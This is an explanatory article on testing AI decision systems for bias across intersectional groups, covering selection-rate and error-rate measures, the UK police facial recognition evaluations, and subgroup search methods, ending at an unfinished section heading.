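# Fairness testing of AI systems across overlapping groups: methods, adversarial probes and their limits

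## What fairness testing measures, and why overlapping groups need their own test

Fairness testing checks whether a system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, medical treatment or a welfare payment treats some groups worse than others. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are traits such as race, sex, age or disability on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. People who test AI systems still use some of the arithmetic that US regulators adopted in the 1970s to check written tests and other hiring procedures.

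The usual fairness test compares single-attribute groups, such as women and men, whose members share one protected attribute. Members of an intersectional group, such as Black women, share a combination of protected attributes. A system can treat an intersectional group badly even when its results for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole look acceptable.

The standard illustration is a US employment case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), which a federal district court in Missouri decided. Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women sued General Motors over its assembly operation in St. Louis. The company had hired no Black women for a number of years, and when it laid off its most recent hires first during a recession, Black women were among the first to lose their jobs. The court considered the sex and race claims separately. General Motors had hired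 white women during the years in question, which suggested to the court that there had been no sex discrimination. The court thought the plaintiffs should pursue the race claim by joining another suit against the company, whose plaintiffs included Black men. It did not accept Black women as a group with a claim of their own.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, attributed this result to a "single-axis framework" that she found throughout antidiscrimination law. The word "intersectional" goes back to that article. She argues that a court that considers only race or only sex ends up looking at the members of each group who are otherwise privileged, so white women stand in for all women and Black men for all Black people. Black women then have a remedy only where their experience matches that of one of these two groups. The same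 problem arises in statistics when an analyst averages a small group into a larger one.

### The basic measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. If 200 women apply for a job and 90 get an interview, the selection rate for women is 45%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50% of the men get an interview, the impact ratio for women is 45/50, or 0.90. New York City's hiring-audit law uses this ratio.

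The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The threshold is a convention, and a lower ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer can still show that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If 99% of men and 95% of women pass a screening step, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold, but women fail five times as often as men.

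The rule's legal basis in the United States weakened in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination. The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which requested it. It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and left other agencies free to continue applying the Guidelines. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate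 Impact Guidance*. Testers can compute an impact ratio whatever happens to the rule, but it is unclear what legal consequence, if any, a low ratio will have.

Testers use error rates to measure how often individual decisions are wrong, which selection rates don't show. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those whose correct answer is "no", and the false negative rate is the share wrongly passed over among those whose correct answer is "yes". Which error does the harm depends on the use. A false positive from a fraud detector sends an honest claimant into an investigation, whereas a false negative from a hiring screen turns away a qualified applicant. Both rates require some record of the correct answer, which is often the hardest thing to get. An employer, for example, seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

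These measures conflict when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is "yes". If an imperfect but useful system has the same error rates in two groups, it will select a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, and a larger share of those selections will be correct. The groups therefore cannot be equal on all three measures at once.

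Suppose a hiring screen misses 20% of qualified applicants and lets through 10% of unqualified ones in each of two groups. Half of group A's applicants are qualified, compared with 30% of group B's. Out of every hundred applicants from each group, the screen selects 45 from group A (40 qualified, 5 not) and 31 from group B (24 qualified, 7 not). The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio is 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. Of the people selected, 89% are qualified in group A and 77% in group B. Whether the screen is fair depends on which of these three comparisons matters most for the decision, and calculation can't determine that.

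### When every average is equal and the groups are not

All of these measures work the same way for intersectional groups as for single-attribute ones. But a tester who computes them only for single attributes can miss a large disparity. For example, an employer might have 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of two sexes and two races, and select them as follows.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Both races |
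|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Men | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An employer selects women and men at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, so every single-attribute impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer selects Black women at 40% and Black men at 60%, which gives Black women an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, below the four-fifths line. White men have the same low ratio, which a test that looked only for harm to Black women would miss.

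Equal results on each attribute separately put no limit on how unequal the results for combinations of attributes can be. If the two cells on one diagonal of the table have rates of 50 + *d* percent and the two on the other have rates of 50 − *d* percent, each row and each column contains one high cell and one low cell of equal size, so its average is 50 percent for any value of *d*. At *d* = 50, the employer takes every Black man and every white woman and nobody else, and the single-attribute ratios are still 1.0.

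Such exact cancellation is contrived. Dilution is more likely, and it is closer to what happened at General Motors. Suppose 180 white women, 180 Black men, 20 Black women and some larger number of white men apply to an employer who hires no Black women and half of every other group. The selection rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%, for women and also for Black applicants. The rate for men and for white applicants is 50%, so both impact ratios are 0.90. The employer passes the four-fifths rule on sex and on race despite excluding every Black woman, because Black women are too few to lower either group's rate below the four-fifths threshold.

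The obvious remedy is to compute the measures for each combination. This quickly becomes difficult, because the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, and recording disability as yes or no makes 80. The number of applicants stays the same, so each group gets smaller and chance alone can produce larger gaps between them.

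### Comparing groups of people, comparing pairs of inputs

The tests described so far are group tests, which compare outcome or error rates between groups of people. They need a record of what the system decided about each person, together with that person's sex, race and any other characteristic under study. Organisations often lack the demographic data. They may never have asked for it, and privacy law may limit what they can do with it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in the European Union. This should make some group tests easier to run there.

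In a paired test, the tester gives the system two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute or a signal of it, and compares the outputs. For instance, the tester can submit the same résumé to a résumé scorer twice, changing only the name, from one common among white men to one common among Black women. The tester only has to be able to query the system, and doesn't need real applicants' data or access to the model's code.

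The two methods can disagree about the same system because a group test measures the whole gap between groups, whatever its cause, while a paired test measures only the system's response to one signal. A scorer that ignores names but marks applicants down for gaps in their employment will pass any paired test that changes only the name. If women in the applicant pool have more career gaps than men, the scorer will still select them at a lower rate, and a group test will show it. A scorer that deducts points for a woman's name may select men and women at equal rates if the women in the pool have stronger résumés. A group test then finds nothing, but a paired test detects the deduction.

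Averaging can also hide bias in paired tests. Suppose the model's direct use of sex and race produced the rates in the table above. Changing a Black woman's application into a Black man's would then raise the chance of selection by 20 percentage points, and changing a white woman's into a white man's would lower it by 20. A tester who averaged these effects over a balanced set of applications would report zero. To find the bias, the tester has to write all four versions of each application and measure the effect of sex separately for each race.

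### What a probe can show

In both kinds of test, the tester has to choose which cases to examine. They can sample ordinary cases or use adversarial fairness probes, which are inputs that someone writes or searches for because they are likely to expose unfair behaviour. (Elsewhere in AI research, "probe" often means a classifier trained on a model's internal activity.) For example, a tester who suspects that a medical chatbot gives less weight to some patients' reports of pain might write cases in which the right treatment depends on those reports.

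A probe that finds a fault proves that the fault exists but not how common it is, because the tester chose the input for its chance of failing. Suppose a tester writes 200 probes and the system responds unfairly to 60 of them. The 30% failure rate applies only to those probes. If one in a thousand real inputs is like them, and the system handles everything else properly, the fault affects about 3 in 10,000 real cases. The true rate could also be higher than 30% if the tester guessed wrongly about where the system is weakest. To estimate the rate, the tester needs a random sample of actual use, or at least a good idea of how often each kind of input occurs there.

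Random samples, by contrast, often miss rare faults. If a fault affects 3 cases in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases will miss it about 74% of the time. A tester who suspects a particular failure can often find it much faster by looking for it directly, and a reproducible example gives developers something to repair and retest. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may be fair or the search may have been poor.

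### Which systems count as high-impact

Governments require this kind of scrutiny only for systems with serious consequences for people, which the United States and South Korea call "high-impact" and the European Union calls "high-risk."

US federal agencies' use of AI is subject to M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to education, housing, credit, employment or government services. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency official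 can rebut the presumption, but only in writing.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an impact assessment and then monitor the system for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. An agency without access to the code, model or data must find another way to test. OMB suggests querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Querying is enough for a paired test, and the vendor's results could support a group test if the evaluation data include demographics. These minimum practices do not prescribe a fairness measure or threshold, or require agencies to examine combinations of attributes. They also do not bind private employers. Within government, small pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

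Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, applied that phrase to hiring in an August 27 memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Screening and scoring applicants is presumed to be high-impact. In the office's view, though, an AI summary of a résumé is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and justifies the decision from it. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. M-25-21 controls wherever the guidance is inconsistent with it. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how carefully officials read the file, which seems hard to verify from outside.

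Article 6 of the EU's AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as a safety component of a machine. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A listed system can be exempt under Article 6(3), with a duty to document the reasons. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the wording as of July 27, 2026.

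That wording reflects an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and is now in force. It postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the obligations begin on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. As of December 2026, a résumé-screening system on the European market therefore belongs to a listed field, but the Act's high-risk obligations do not yet bind its provider.

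South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee explains that an AI system is high-impact if it is likely to endanger or significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in one of the areas the Act names. These areas include hiring, loan screening, decisions about public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by presidential decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The Ministry of Science and ICT has issued guidelines for deciding whether a system qualifies.

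## Face recognition: error rates for named combinations of sex and race

The simplest way to test intersectional groups is to name them in advance by crossing two or three attributes, then build a test set with enough people in each group. The tester runs the system on everyone in the set and compares the groups' error rates. Face recognition suits this method because the tester knows who is in each photograph, so the data include the correct answers, which employers rarely have. The method cannot find a disparity in a group that the tester did not name.

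### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the method widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Existing face datasets were of little use to them because most of the people pictured had lighter skin (about 80% in IJB-A and 86% in Adience, two popular datasets). A product could therefore misclassify most dark-skinned women and still score well.

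Gender Shades used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments together had a wide range of skin tones and a large share of women. The researchers labelled each politician's sex from the name, the title (such as "Ms") and the photograph. They labelled skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women were the smallest of the four groups, with about 270 people.

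Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

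All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Face++ and IBM misclassified more than a third of them, while random guessing would misclassify about half. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people as a whole, but it misclassified almost none of the men and over a third of the women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, six months after the first study named the companies, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public naming probably pushed the first three companies to improve. The evidence for this is incomplete because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos at the earlier date, and the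 named companies knew what sort of faces the auditors would use.

Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. That is correct, and it limits what we can conclude about policing from Gender Shades. When police search a database for a face, the error to worry about is a match to the wrong person, and measuring that error requires a different kind of test.

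### The Police National Database test

Police across the UK search for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, compares each face with the photographs and returns a list of the most similar ones. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software and published the results, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), that December.

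The laboratory measured the hit rate, the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. It also measured the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people absent from the database that return a candidate. Both rates depend on the match threshold, the similarity score that a database image must exceed to be returned as a candidate.

The test used a dataset of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, and they stated their own gender and ethnicity. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women, 86 white men and 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity. Each supplied about ten photographs, including mugshot-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers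 in a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But such a search always returns somebody, even when the right person isn't in the database, so false positives can be measured only once the tester sets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. By sex, it was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

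None of these figures comes near the rate for the worst-affected group. Among Black subjects, the FPIR was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The published average follows from the cell sizes:

(60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4%) ÷ 111 = 5.5%

Black men had a lower rate than the 2.7% average for all volunteers, but someone who saw only the results by ethnicity would conclude that they had a serious problem with this software. The results by sex are also misleading, because the disadvantage they show for women fell almost entirely on Black women, who made up 30% of the women in the test but produced more than three-quarters of the women's average. Without them, the women's FPIR is about 1.2%, slightly lower than the men's. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0%, although chance could easily explain that difference.

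The gap between Black women and Black men would be unlikely to arise by chance. The laboratory used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally variable. The standard errors were 2.6 percentage points for the women and 0.3 for the men, so the gap of 9.5 points was about 3.6 times its standard error, with a p-value below 0.001. The women's standard error is large because a woman who resembles someone in the database tends to trigger a false match in photo after photo, so the sample is effectively 60 people rather than about 590 searches.

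The laboratory made about a dozen main comparisons and did not correct for their number because it considered this unnecessary. Under a strict correction, the difference between Black women and Black men would remain statistically significant, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) would not. The ratios are also less reliable than the absolute differences. Dividing 9.9% by the 0.1% for white women gives a ratio of about 100, but that 0.1% probably represents a single false match.

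### How the match threshold changes the disparity

The sizes of these gaps depend heavily on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory reported results at five settings:

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | FPIR, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
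| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in 8 more searches out of every 1,000 but raises the overall FPIR twelvefold. It also widens the FPIR gap between Black women and white men from about 10 percentage points to 63. However, the ratio of the two groups' FPIRs falls from about 24 at a threshold of 0.75 to 8.5 at 0.70. A tester who reported only ratios could therefore present 0.70 as the fairer threshold, even though it returns a false candidate in most searches for Black women who are not in the database.

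A high threshold removes the false positives but leaves a disparity in missed matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the hit rate was 99.0% for Asian men and 83.0% for Black men, and the differences between the three ethnic groups were statistically significant. The laboratory gives this disparity less weight because a missed match has little effect on the person in the photograph, though it might matter more to a victim of the crime.

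A false positive puts at risk someone already in the database, whom the software offers as a possible suspect. Candidates usually share the sex and ethnicity of the face in the search image, so a high FPIR for Black women mostly affects other Black women whom police have photographed. How often each group is affected depends on whose faces the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, the share of Black women fell to 9% and that of white men rose to 29%.

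The laboratory concluded from this that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But the reweighting doesn't remove the algorithm's bias. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests in those figures and Black women for about 1%, yet Black women still appeared as false top candidates at roughly nine times their share of arrests.

### The dispute over which threshold police used

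The Home Office did not publish the threshold setting that police used. It said that at this setting the software returned a true match in over 99% of searches where one existed, and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to include some demographic groups incorrectly. In the laboratory's table, hit rates above 99% occur at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police used a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women is at least 9.9%, which suggests that the "limited set of circumstances" included ordinary use.

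The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, according to internal documents, police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing investigative leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council and the Home Office refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

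A fall from 56% to 14% hurts investigators only if many of the lost leads were correct, which can't be determined from those percentages. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced true matches by about 7 percentage points, a much smaller drop. But street images are worse than laboratory images, so true matches would also score lower on them.

Later figures suggest that the permissive setting stayed in place. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites inspection figures showing that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. In the data protection regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite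 regular contact with the Home Office and police, and called this "disappointing".

### The same volunteers, other algorithms

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia as the replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Every true match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and no false candidate scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore produced no errors for any group.

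Differences reappear outside that range. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until the overall FPIR reached 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women, 0.8% for Black men and 1.9% for white men. Cognitec's closest setting had an overall FPIR of 2.7% and a rate of 9.9% for Black women. Idemia's disparity was smaller even with its threshold set too low, and the laboratory did not find it statistically significant. At a very high threshold, Idemia's software missed Black women more often than Black men, with hit rates of 90.2% and 95.3%, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.04).

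The laboratory counted a system as equitable if its groups showed no difference, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it had no real consequences for the people affected. The significance criterion is easier to meet in a small test, because small samples seldom produce significant differences.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of live recognition in March 2026 had this problem. Live recognition compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and a match can lead an officer to question someone in the street. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a watchlist of 180,000 faces and 2022 footage of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, there were only seven false alerts, from three people. The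 group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software mistook for someone else on half of her walks.

The laboratory found no significant difference at this threshold and judged the algorithm equitable there, but acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 50 the differences were significant, and the FPIR for Black women was 2.67%. Whether that was acceptable depended on the size of the watchlist. While FPIR is low, it rises roughly in proportion to the number of faces on the list, so the laboratory divided its results by 10 and by 100 to estimate rates for shorter lists. With 18,000 faces, the rate for Black women would be about 2.7 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests for most operations. With 1,800 faces it would be about 0.3 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the algorithm equitable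 at a threshold of 50 with a list of that size.

Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reported that police forces can lower the threshold without judicial oversight, and that some live systems run at 0.6 on their own scale, although the laboratory recommends 0.64. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

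Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million images for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In one-to-many searches of US mugshots, the kind of search UK police run, false positive rates were particularly high for Black women. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no disparity between groups, which suggests that the disparity is not inherent in the technology.

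NIST's continuing evaluation crosses sex with age and region of birth. According to a Federation of American Scientists publication cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares the extremes among many narrow groups, so it will naturally exceed any ratio from the UK's six cells, and both underlying rates may be very low. It does mean that a system can lead on overall accuracy and still have a large disparity between particular groups.

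### Categories, labels and photographs

The National Physical Laboratory compared Asian, Black and white subjects because these are the largest groups in the UK population and in arrest records. That is a sensible priority for a police system, but it leaves no separate rate for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory also didn't break down its age results by sex or race. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41, so the rate for young Black women could be well above the 9.9% for Black women overall. The dataset is too small to estimate that rate with much confidence, since dividing 60 women among four age bands leaves about 15 in each.

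The source of the labels also affects what a result means. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned sex themselves, and they chose skin type over race because racial categories vary between countries and include people who look very different. Skin type is also closer to what a camera records. The UK volunteers described their own ethnicity, which is closer to what discrimination law protects and matches the categories used in police statistics, but people of the same ethnicity can look very different. Both studies sorted everyone into two sexes.

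The laboratory test probably differs most from police work in its photographs. The test images included selfies and outdoor pictures in uncontrolled light, and volunteers could wear sunglasses. But the faces were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and no images came from CCTV. The laboratory acknowledges that image quality varies in real use and that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit it. Idemia's wide gap between true and false matches could therefore shrink or close on blurred images.

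The custody photographs can be poor as well. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only about 2% of the force's searches led to a match, and that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching.

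The national database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's and so contains many more lookalikes, which probably makes false positives at any given threshold more common in real use. The laboratory also used equal numbers of each group, whereas a database of people in custody presumably contains far more white men than Black women. White men's false positive rate would then rise the most, because most false candidates come from the same group as the face in the search. The laboratory may therefore have understated the error rates in real use and overstated the ratio between groups.

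### Human checks and the government's response

The Home Office's main defence was that no decision is based on the software alone. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review every potential match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test whether this review removes the bias. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

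The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined these checks and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored images.) In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. The findings do not show how often human review catches a false match, but they give reason to doubt that it always does. CaraComp reports from the inspection that police did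 not always log their searches, which makes the reviews harder to assess.

The government had announced its plans a week earlier, on November 4. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says a new watchdog will oversee police use of the technology and can seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The government's formal reply to its consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), says the framework will also cover other public bodies and similar technologies. The Home Office now describes the replacement algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than a test with no errors among 401 people can support. Forces can start adopting the algorithm in 2027, a year later than the Home Office had expected when the laboratory's results came out.

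The rules do not exist yet. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster welcomed the plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge, who would judge whether each application works, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The Home Office promises independent testing for bias by "age, gender or race". A developer could meet that wording by testing each attribute separately. For the current algorithm, this would have shown error rates of 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but not the 9.9% rate for Black women.

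## Subgroup search: looking for the worst-treated group among thousands

In each face recognition test described above, someone first chose the groups to compare. In a subgroup search, the tester chooses only the attributes, and an algorithm searches the groups they define to find the one treated worst. This can reveal a disparity that nobody thought to look for.

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require a "yes" on each attribute, require a "no", or ignore it, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 groups. These range from the whole population, which ignores all ten attributes, to the 1,024 groups that specify every one. Attributes with more than two values, such as race and age, produce even more groups. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, counted 1,229 groups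 in a US census dataset with four protected attributes and 56,008,799 in one with twelve, about 400 times the number of people in the second dataset. A computer can easily check 59,049 groups one at a time, but thirty yes-or-no attributes would give about 200 trillion.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Much of the later work builds on *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). A system shows fairness gerrymandering when it looks fair on each protected attribute separately but treats some combination of attributes badly. The paper's example is the extreme case described earlier, a classifier that accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. The term comes from elections, where a party draws district boundaries to its own advantage, but the unfairness need not be deliberate. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods can produce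 similar violations on real data.

An imperfect classifier can't treat every possible set of people equally, because its error rate is 100% on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule over the protected attributes can pick out. The rule might be a combination such as "Black and female", or a weighted sum of attributes that must exceed a cutoff.

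They score each group by multiplying its size by its disparity:

score = (group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

A system passes at a tolerance γ (gamma) if no group scores above γ. The false-positive version uses the gap in false positive rates and counts only group members whose correct answer is "no".

In the earlier table of 400 applicants, the employer selects 200 people, including 40 of the 100 Black women, so the score for Black women is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The employer would have to select ten more Black women to match the overall rate of 50%, and ten is 2.5% of all applicants. The score is therefore the number of unequal decisions as a share of the whole population.

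This makes the measure lenient towards disparities in small groups. If a group is 1% of the population and its selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, it scores 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 and passes a tolerance of 0.01. A group that makes up half the population gets the same score for a gap of one point. At that tolerance, a group smaller than 1% passes however large its gap is, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

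An employer could even exclude a group entirely and pass. The employer described earlier, who hires half of every group except Black women and never hires them, would pass if 620 white men, 180 white women, 180 Black men and 20 Black women applied. The overall hiring rate would be 49%, so Black women would score 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098. That is the highest score of any group defined by sex and race, but it is just within the tolerance. A tester who checks only the verdict, and not which group scored highest, will miss the problem.

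Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably from a sample. The weighting also means that the number of people needed to estimate every group's score to a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

Auditors can therefore collect enough data, but searching it may be infeasible. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem, in which an auditing algorithm tries to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone, without needing the other information the system used, such as test scores or credit history.

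In the example with 400 applicants, the auditor might predict rejection for Black women and selection for everyone else. This rule is right about the 60 Black women whom the employer rejected and the 160 other people whom it selected, or 220 of the 400 applicants (55%). Guessing would be right half the time, so the rule gains 5 percentage points, or 0.05. That is twice the group's score of 0.025, and the same relation holds for any group when the overall selection rate is 50%. The most accurate rule therefore identifies the group with the highest score. When the overall rate is different, the auditor weights the two kinds of wrong prediction differently. To audit false positives, the auditor uses only people whose correct answer is "no".

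Theorists call this kind of prediction problem agnostic learning. The task is to find a good rule in a given class when perhaps no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. In the worst case this is computationally intractable, even for rules that just combine yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can audit every dataset in reasonable (polynomial) time. But real datasets may be much easier than the worst case. Methods such as logistic regression often find accurate rules in practice, and wherever they do, they can also find unfairly treated groups.

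Anyone with the data can quickly compute the score of a group that a search has found, so the difficulty of searching affects only negative results. If a fast method finds no group above the tolerance, it may have missed one.

### The game between a learner and an auditor

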